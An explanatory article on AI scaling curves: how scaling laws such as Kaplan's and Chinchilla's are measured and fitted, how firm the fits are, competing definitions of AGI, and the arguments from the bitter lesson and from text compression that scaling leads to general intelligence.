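# Do AI scaling curves show a path toward general capability?

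## What is plotted on a scaling curve, and what would it mean to call it directed?

A scaling curve plots the performance of AI systems against the resources used to build them or against their release dates. Most scaling curves concern large language models, the neural networks that learn by predicting text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known early curves come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that prediction error falls smoothly as models get larger, read more text and use more computation. Companies have since spent heavily on increasing all three.

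Some researchers think scaling curves show a path toward general capability, meaning competence across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others accept all the plotted data but deny that it shows such a path. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "scaling curve" for graphs of quite different things.

### The quantities on the axes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the adjustable numbers in that series, which are called parameters. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

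Researchers score a model on held-out text, which is text not used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues held out about 660 million tokens of web text for this. The score for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model gave one token a probability of one half and the next a probability of one tenth. The scores are 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.50, is the loss. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.5, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both numbers, and each can be calculated from the other. The loss cannot reach zero, nor the perplexity one, because nobody could always predict the next word of a novel. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and its size is unknown.

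Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for it. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which adds 4. So

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

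The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which is small unless the model reads very long passages at once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this rule, training it took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

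Everything so far concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model solves tasks, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that pre-training creates latent capabilities and later techniques draw them out. He also concedes that a loss curve can miss a large improvement, because letting a model reason in writing before it answers makes it far more capable but does not reduce its perplexity at all.

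### Why the lines are straight

The curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted are power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. In their runs, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and it made no difference whether the doubling went from one million to two million or from half a billion to a billion. If L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and k and a are constants, the law reads L = (k/N)^a. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

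log L = a log k − a log N,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. On logarithmic axes, where each step along the axis is a multiplication, the points therefore fall on a line.

The straight line on logarithmic axes can be misleading because it shows diminishing returns. Each further 5% reduction in loss requires doubling the number of parameters, so on ordinary axes the same points drop steeply and then flatten out. The line is straight because the returns have so far diminished at a steady rate.

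Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the line within the range they tested, but pointed out that it must eventually bend because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers usually account for this by adding the irreducible loss to the formula as a constant, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn do in their review for physicists, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). They warn readers not to take the word "law" in the physicist's sense, because the slope can change with how the data is prepared, and even the form of the equation may be an artefact of the fitting method.

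### Three kinds of curve

Of the graphs considered here, those of loss in controlled training runs come closest to a laboratory experiment. A team trains many models by the same recipe and deliberately varies their size, the amount of text or the compute. When it changes only the size, it can attribute the change in loss to size. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on one collection of web pages. The formula fitted to such results is a scaling law in the proper sense.

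Other graphs put test scores on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal one, with each point a different developer's model. The scores come from downstream tasks, the things people want done, such as answering exam questions. Here nobody has held anything steady. Hoffmann and colleagues list the parameters and tokens of several models of the time, and the rule of six turns these into compute:

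| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

(Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10²³, so the rule falls about an eighth short in that case.) Megatron-Turing NLG had the most parameters and the most compute in the table, yet Chinchilla beat it on a large range of tasks. Chinchilla also beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with the same compute budget, by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The difference came from how DeepMind divided the budget between parameters and text. On a graph of scores against compute, a discovery like this appears as scatter around the line or makes the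 line steeper than compute alone would.

A time trend plots the best score against the date and leaves out resources. The score may be an exam result or a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete. As a small example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two OpenAI models on a broad battery of cognitive tests, with 27% for GPT-4, from 2023, and 57% for GPT-5, from 2025. Larger models, better data, new training methods and longer reasoning all arrived in those two years, and the graph shows only their combined effect.

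Some graphs combine these kinds. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, discusses an OpenAI graph that plots loss against release date. Different kinds of curve can also diverge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads the same graph as showing little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If he is right, most of the gain from 27% to 57% happened while the loss curve was nearly flat.

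### Four claims of rising strength

When people say that the curves show a path, they may be asserting any of the following.

1. The curve describes past systems.
2. Adding scale causes the improvement.
3. What improves is a broad ability.
4. Continuing leads to general capability.

Description requires the least evidence of these, though the warning from Lavie and colleagues about fits applies even here. The evidence for causation depends on the graph. Controlled runs give good evidence that scale lowers the loss, within the range and with the recipe that the team tested. A comparison across developers gives much weaker evidence that scale raises exam scores, as Chinchilla shows.

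A loss curve alone cannot support the claim of breadth. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on language tasks, and called this important to investigate. Better results on many tasks would still leave room for doubt. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the model any general capacity to reason. Exam scores would be expected to rise whether or not he is right.

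The last claim is usually called the scaling hypothesis. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines it as the proposition that more parameters, data and compute, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements", will yield systems approaching general intelligence. If any new method that works counts as a refinement, almost no outcome could refute the hypothesis. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects a bolder version, which holds that the structure of general intelligence is already latent in large and varied data and that a big enough model will extract it. The book accepts that the scaling curves are real but denies that they lead to general intelligence. It holds that scale produces "broader narrow intelligence", meaning systems that cover more of the tasks they trained on but still depend on human design choices.

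Not every one of the four claims depends on the one before it. A forecaster who extends a time trend doesn't need to claim that scale is the cause. She only needs the causes, whatever they were, to keep arriving at the same rate. Her position is easier to state but harder to check, because she can't point to a single input whose supply would determine whether the trend continues.

### Directed toward what?

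A curve is "directed" in a weak sense if it keeps moving the same way on one measure, as the loss curves from controlled runs clearly do. In a stronger sense, a directed curve is getting closer to an endpoint. A runner who takes a second off her mile every season is improving steadily, but her mile times can't show whether she is on her way to becoming a good decathlete, because they don't measure her ability in other events, such as the javelin.

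Loss does have its own endpoint, the irreducible loss, which only a perfect predictor of that kind of text would reach. Nobody has shown at what loss, if any, a predictor becomes generally capable. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a possible shared benchmark for general intelligence, reasoning that new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. He grants in the same post that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about. A definition of general capability as an endpoint has to come from outside the curve, and the published definitions differ.

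OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a standard of output, and it depends on what the economy pays for and how well people do that work.

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They take ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% is AGI. They say that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

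In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also arrive at ten faculties, but their list differs and includes attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition. They do not combine the ten into a single score. For each faculty, they would report the share of a human sample that the system outperforms, so a system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that all talk of "human level" lacks a fixed comparison group. Burnell and colleagues address this objection by choosing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes the comparison measurable, but a different sample would move the endpoint.

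An AI could meet one of these standards and miss another. A system that cannot form lasting memories but keeps excellent notes in a file might do most paid work and so satisfy the Charter. It would still lose a tenth of the marks from Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to test the underlying ability rather than a workaround. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so they might count the file. Conversely, an AI that equalled a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer.

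The choice also affects how we read a rising line. A straight line through the two scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, 27% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 57% for GPT-5 in 2025, reaches 100% in about 2028. The component scores give reason to doubt that projection. Two abilities, mathematics and reading and writing, supplied 10 of the 30 points gained, but both now have full marks and cannot raise the total further. The ability to store new long-term memories scored zero in both years. It alone accounts for 10 of the 43 points still missing, and the trend does not show when it will start to improve. (The scores date from October 2025, and newer models have come out since.) *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the plain average for hiding this kind of imbalance and proposes averages that penalise weak abilities more. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores instead of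 adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero, so the line no longer rises.

Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These gaps also limit nearly every published curve, because a graph cannot show whether an ability has changed if nobody has measured it.

By September 2026 the argument had moved on to whether AGI had already been reached. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard set-up. Live Science's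 *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that the organisation behind the benchmark did not accept even the higher score as proof of AGI, because its puzzles are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

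## How are scaling laws measured, and how firm are the fits?

Scaling laws are stronger evidence than the other curves because they come from controlled training runs. Developers also use them for planning. A company can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of training text based on results from smaller models. If the fits are imprecise, those plans are less reliable, and so is any argument that extends the curves further.

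### From training runs to a formula

A team trains a separate model for each of many combinations of model size and amount of text. It also sets each run's hyperparameters, which are values chosen in advance that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes a procedure in which the team tries several hyperparameter settings for each combination of model size and text amount and keeps only the run with the lowest loss. The result is a list of the number of parameters, number of tokens and loss for each combination.

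The team then picks a formula with a few unknown constants, and a computer searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the recorded losses. Those values depend on how the team measures closeness. Hoffmann and colleagues used a measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. When they relaxed the limit, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted the large ones badly.

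The last step is to predict the result of a training run larger than any in the fit and then, if money allows, carry out that run. A good fit alone proves little, since a formula with five free constants can pass close to a smooth set of points and still predict poorly outside their range.

### From Hestness to Chinchilla

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, published an influential early set of measurements. They varied the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and in each field the error fell as a power law. The exponent, which sets the slope of the line on a log-log plot, was between about 0.07 and 0.35, while earlier and mostly theoretical work had pointed to 0.5 or more. Quadrupling the data halves the error with an exponent of 0.5, but reduces it by only 9% with an exponent of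 0.07. Changing the network's design moved the line up or down without changing its slope, which varied only with the task.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to model size and compute, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Multiplying parameters, data or compute by ten therefore lowers the loss by 16%, 20% or 11% respectively, provided that nothing else limits performance. Changing the network's proportions without changing its number of parameters, for example by making it deeper and narrower, changed the loss by a few percent at most.

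"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, its exponents imply a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

Their equations showed that this could not go on forever. If data grows so slowly, the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. The two predictions cross at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though Kaplan and colleagues warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point. Within two years, Megatron-Turing NLG was trained with about that much compute.

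Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for several durations and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes within each, and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. Third, they fitted one equation to all the final losses. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, against 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. Size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly threefold for every tenfold increase in compute. Repeating the second method gave 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

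Those three exponents look nearly identical, but small differences grow when someone extends the line. The methods recommend these amounts of text:

| Model size | Training-curve method | Fixed-budget method | Formula method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens | 27 billion tokens |
| 67 billion parameters | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
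| 10 trillion parameters | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

Chinchilla tested the prediction at large scale, with about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, and it beat Gopher as predicted. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single pair of large models that differed in more than the split. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two set-ups on a model of 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's did clearly better, so the split does not explain all of its lead over Gopher. In a smaller but cleaner comparison, they used 10²¹ FLOP to train each of two models, one with 4.7 billion parameters, about the size Kaplan's law recommends, and one with 2.8 billion, following their own law. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

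### The formula and its compute exponent

The equation from the formula method has become the standard one. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, it reads

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

and the published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The middle term is a penalty for the model's limited size, and the last is a penalty for the limited text it has seen. Why the penalties should follow power laws is a matter for theory, which comes later.

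For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083, and the data penalty is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. The predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Gopher was four times as large as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Its size penalty is smaller, at 0.052, but its data penalty is 0.251, which brings the predicted loss to 1.99. By this formula, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, while its smaller training set raised it by 0.09.

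The same equation shows how fast loss falls when a developer splits the budget well. Suppose the budget is fixed. Because compute is about 6ND, making the model 1% larger means giving it about 1% less text. The larger size reduces the size penalty by α percent of its value, and the missing text raises the data penalty by β percent of its value. At the best split these two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

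The two penalties therefore stay in a constant ratio as the budget grows, which means that N^α must grow in proportion to D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND, where C is compute, gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)),

where ∝ means "grows in proportion to". Putting these back into the penalties gives

loss − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the published constants, the compute exponent is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above E.

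This exponent is three times the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, but it does not mean faster improvement, because it applies only to the excess while theirs applies to the whole loss. At Chinchilla's scale the excess is about 0.25. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of that, which lowers the whole loss by less than 4%, compared with the 11% that Kaplan's exponent would give. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. As the excess shrinks, each tenfold increase in compute takes a smaller share off the whole loss, so the line on logarithmic axes bends.

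The derivation also explains the well-known rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so it stays constant only if the two exponents are equal. With the published values, the ratio would rise by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than the rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run.

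### Why two careful teams disagreed

Kaplan and Hoffmann used the same kind of network and the same general method, but their advice differed enough to affect what companies built. Several models of the time, including GPT-3 and Gopher, followed Kaplan's earlier advice.

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan and colleagues overestimated how fast the best model size grows with compute because of how they set the learning rate. Researchers normally lower the learning rate over a training run, and the loss drops as the steps get smaller. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models and recorded losses along the way. A model partway through that schedule is still taking large steps, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. This made short training runs look worse than they were. The error is largest at small compute budgets,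 where every run is short, so the best model size there looks too small and its growth with budget looks too steep.

Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, because the points then fell on a cleaner line. This hardly matters in a large model, and one of their biggest had about 80 million parameters in the table and 1.5 billion elsewhere. But one of their small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 6.4 million in the table and only 390,000 elsewhere. Since most of their runs were small, the omission distorted the fit where they had the most data.

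Porian and colleagues (2024) changed Kaplan's choices one at a time until the results agreed with Chinchilla's. They found three causes for the disagreement. The first was a difference in what the teams counted when measuring model size and compute. The second was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which was too long for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should finish training after one billion tokens. The third was that small and large models need different hyperparameters. Porian and colleagues also found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential to Chinchilla's result, which counts against Hoffmann's explanation of the disagreement.

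The dispute was about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Both sides accepted that loss falls smoothly with scale. The best split is hard to measure because loss changes little near the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer can therefore miss the best split by a wide margin without using much more compute, which also makes it easy for an experimenter to miss it without noticing.

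### The refit

One of Hoffmann's three methods disagreed with the other two. For Gopher's compute budget, the published formula from that method gives an optimal size of about 32 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion for this method, still well below the size they chose. To investigate, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from the published graphs and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

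The published constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and their margin of error was implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455 under the formula method, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs. With the new constants, the best model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the model DeepMind had built. The refit confirmed the practical advice and brought the three methods into agreement.

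It changed other things, though. The compute exponent rises from 0.154 to 0.178, and the estimated floor rises by 0.13. Here is the predicted loss under each set of constants when the developer uses the best split:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| 5.8 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.77 | 1.86 |
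| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At 10²¹ FLOP, within the range of the experiments, the losses predicted by the two sets of constants differ by about 0.02. At a thousand times Gopher's budget they differ by 0.09, as much as the entire excess loss predicted there by the published constants. Chinchilla's remaining room for improvement is 0.25 under the published constants and 0.16 under the new ones.

### What tuning can hide

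A single error in a famous paper matters more because other scaling laws are hard to check. In *(Mis)fitting Scaling Laws*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. They also judged laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable, which is a problem because most researchers can afford only small models.

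In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the tuning is at fault rather than the small models themselves. They trained models of about 4 million to 268 million parameters, each size double the last. They fitted the law to the sizes up to 34 million, used the next two sizes to check their choices, and kept the largest for the final test. At each size they drew hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate, the length of the warm-up and the number of sequences per training step, and they trained over 800 versions of each of the smallest models.

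They then checked how the result depended on the number of settings tried per model size. With 4 settings, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the points were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly, and its predictions became accurate only at 256.

Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit for prediction error) of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries have about a 28% chance of finding a good setting for the smallest model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A team that tries only a few settings will therefore tend to record its small models as worse than they are, by amounts that vary from size to size, so its data points will reflect luck in the search as well as the effect of scale.

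Lourie and colleagues also counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, because they were judging how well the laws predict loss, not how the laws divide a compute budget between model size and data. They found that lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the prediction error on the largest models by 98%, but the law was still recognisable without this step.

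The pattern becomes clearer as the measurements improve, which suggests that scaling laws are real regularities and not accidents of sloppy method. But the law describes the lowest loss achievable at each size, and an ordinary set of training runs may not come near it.

### What the same points leave open

Even a well-tuned scaling law is much firmer near its data than far from it. Lourie and colleagues drew separate samples of 128 runs at each of their four smallest sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The curves agreed closely over the range of the runs but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly between samples.

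Researchers infer the irreducible loss from how much the curve has started to flatten, and in small models the flattening is slight. A lower floor with a slower approach can give almost the same curve over the measured range as a higher floor with a faster approach. The refit of Chinchilla, for example, has a higher floor (E) and a larger compute exponent than the original fit. Estimates from different text are also estimates of different quantities. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to runs on another web collection in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and got a floor of 1.87. Part of the difference from the Chinchilla estimates may be that some text is harder to predict.

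The uncertainty can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared a network design that rescales its internal numbers before each block of computation (pre-norm) with one that rescales them afterward (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves crossed beyond those sizes, and post-norm eventually did better. When they fitted the same training runs with one shared irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favored pre-norm, which was also easier to tune, and advised against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone.

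Results on Chinchilla's data support the same conclusion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, reports that the Chinchilla equation describes the full set of Hoffmann's runs well, but that its predictions for larger, held-out runs got worse as the compute gap between those runs and the fitted ones widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve in what should have been a straight line. When they fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their best results, the lines had different slopes. They left the curve out of their formula and noted that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

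A different formula may also fit the same points. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws, which look on logarithmic axes like straight segments joined by smooth bends. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as allowing a transition between scaling regimes. Each bend adds three constants to the formula, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. These constants help when the data contain a bend, but they can't reveal one beyond the data. If a bend comes far enough beyond the largest training run, more careful fitting can't distinguish the broken law from the unbroken one, because both give practically the same losses for every model that anyone has trained.

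## Why do some researchers read the curves as a path to general intelligence?

Nobody can tell from the measured points alone where a loss curve will flatten. Researchers who expect scaling to end in general intelligence therefore need more than the points. They add a claim about the history of AI and a claim about what it takes to predict text. Put as strongly as possible, their argument runs:

1. General methods that can use more and more computation have, in the long run, beaten methods built on human knowledge of the subject.
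2. Next-token prediction is such a method, and a model that keeps improving at it has to represent what the text is about, including the reasoning behind it.
3. Prediction has improved regularly with scale, and the improvement has not stopped.
4. People have written down examples of nearly every kind of thinking, so a good enough predictor would be competent at most cognitive tasks.
5. Developers can reach that level of prediction before they run out of compute, text or money.

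Advocates conclude that continued scaling leads to general capability. They have written at length about history and prediction, but much less about whether the required level can be reached.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws one main lesson from seventy years of AI research: general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, bases this on four fields. Chess researchers had tried to encode what strong players understand, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves. Search won again in Go about twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.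 In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. The available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so building in expert knowledge is at first the best way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer period, compute grows enormously, but the built-in knowledge has made the method too complicated to benefit from the increase.

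This is a good reason to prefer methods that scale, but a weaker reason to expect generality, because the winning systems in these examples were specialists. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. The lesson also isn't specific to language models. Sutton names search and learning as the methods that scale, and he wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model that learns from human writing starts with much of what people have discovered, so one could cite that sentence against language models as easily as for them.

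### Why predicting text might require understanding it

In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Pachocki describes a pre-trained model as a compressor in the literal sense. If a model gives the next character a probability of one half, a computer can store that character in one bit. At a probability of one eighth, it needs three bits. The average prediction error, measured in bits, is therefore the number of bits needed per character of compressed text, so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

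The fullest argument from compression to intelligence comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he wrote in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He describes what a model has to learn at each stage, with rough figures for the error:

| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
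| Which words occur together | under 3 |
| Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

A model first makes large gains by learning easy things, then smaller gains by learning harder ones. In Gwern's example, Janelle ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on the pronoun, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence, although no human reader would make the mistake. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is still alive makes an even smaller difference to the average. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", and Pachocki agrees that as perplexity nears its floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

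Gwern argues that with enough varied data, a model does better to learn the underlying regularity than to memorise examples. A network could store thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition takes up, but it can't store every sum on the internet, so the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them. There is some direct evidence that networks learn such regularities. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the believer cites an experiment in which researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, yet they could reconstruct the position from its internals.

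The Othello result shows that prediction can produce a model of the subject, but Othello has a small board and fixed rules, so it is unclear how far this extends to physics or office politics. Also, if "the last bits are deepest" and the abilities that matter most barely change the average loss, then the average loss is a poor way to detect them. A model could improve its loss by the same amount by learning the birthplaces of minor footballers. Gwern's own reasons for doubt include the possibility that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever reaching the higher levels of thought, or might need more text than exists before the signal from reasoning was strong enough.

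Matching humans at text prediction is also a doubtful sign of general intelligence. Gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model understands text if it predicts it as well as a person does. Patel's sceptic replies that models had already overtaken people at prediction by 2023, when few would have called them generally intelligent. Models could do this by knowing far more names, phrases and formats than any reader, which would more than make up for their mistakes in the rare places where a person would think.

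Sceptics also object that compression is something an intelligent process does, not intelligence itself. Einstein was clever because he could discover relativity, and knowing the theory didn't make him any cleverer. On this view, the training procedure makes the discoveries and the model contains the results. The objection holds only if the trained model can't itself learn. GPT-3 impressed Gwern because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had trained it to do so.

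### The improvement has been regular

Gwern had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its loss still matched the trend. Patel's believer adds that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. Loss was still falling in OpenAI's internal measurements in 2026.

Gwern describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a halving of the loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits, while the formula behind the 1.73 appears to give natural-log units. In those units GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the drop was about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, since the new abilities came with a smaller drop. But it doesn't show which abilities the next drop will bring. Gwern wrote that he didn't know, and that he knew of nobody who did. Pachocki made much the same point in 2026, saying it was not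 clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular losses.

### Why should loss follow a power law?

A theory of the power law could strengthen the argument if it explained why the trend should continue, and even more if it had implications for tasks unlike those in the training data. Physicists and computer scientists have developed several theories, which propose different mechanisms.

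*The dimension of the data.* Suppose the examples that a model has to handle differ from one another in d independent ways. One can picture them as points in a d-dimensional cube. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, imagine a network using its N parameters to divide that cube into about N small cells, with a simple approximation in each. If a cell has sides of length s, there are s^(−d) cells, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). For a smooth target and a piecewise linear approximation, the error within a cell grows as s², and the usual loss functions square it. Hence

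loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d).

The exponent is 4/d, so data with more dimensions gives a flatter line. Sharma and Kaplan tested this with small "student" networks that learned to imitate a random "teacher" network. As they gave the teacher more inputs, 4 divided by the measured exponent rose in step, as predicted. The match was weaker for language, where the exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 in a GPT-type model. They regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, and the language exponent is well above that limit.

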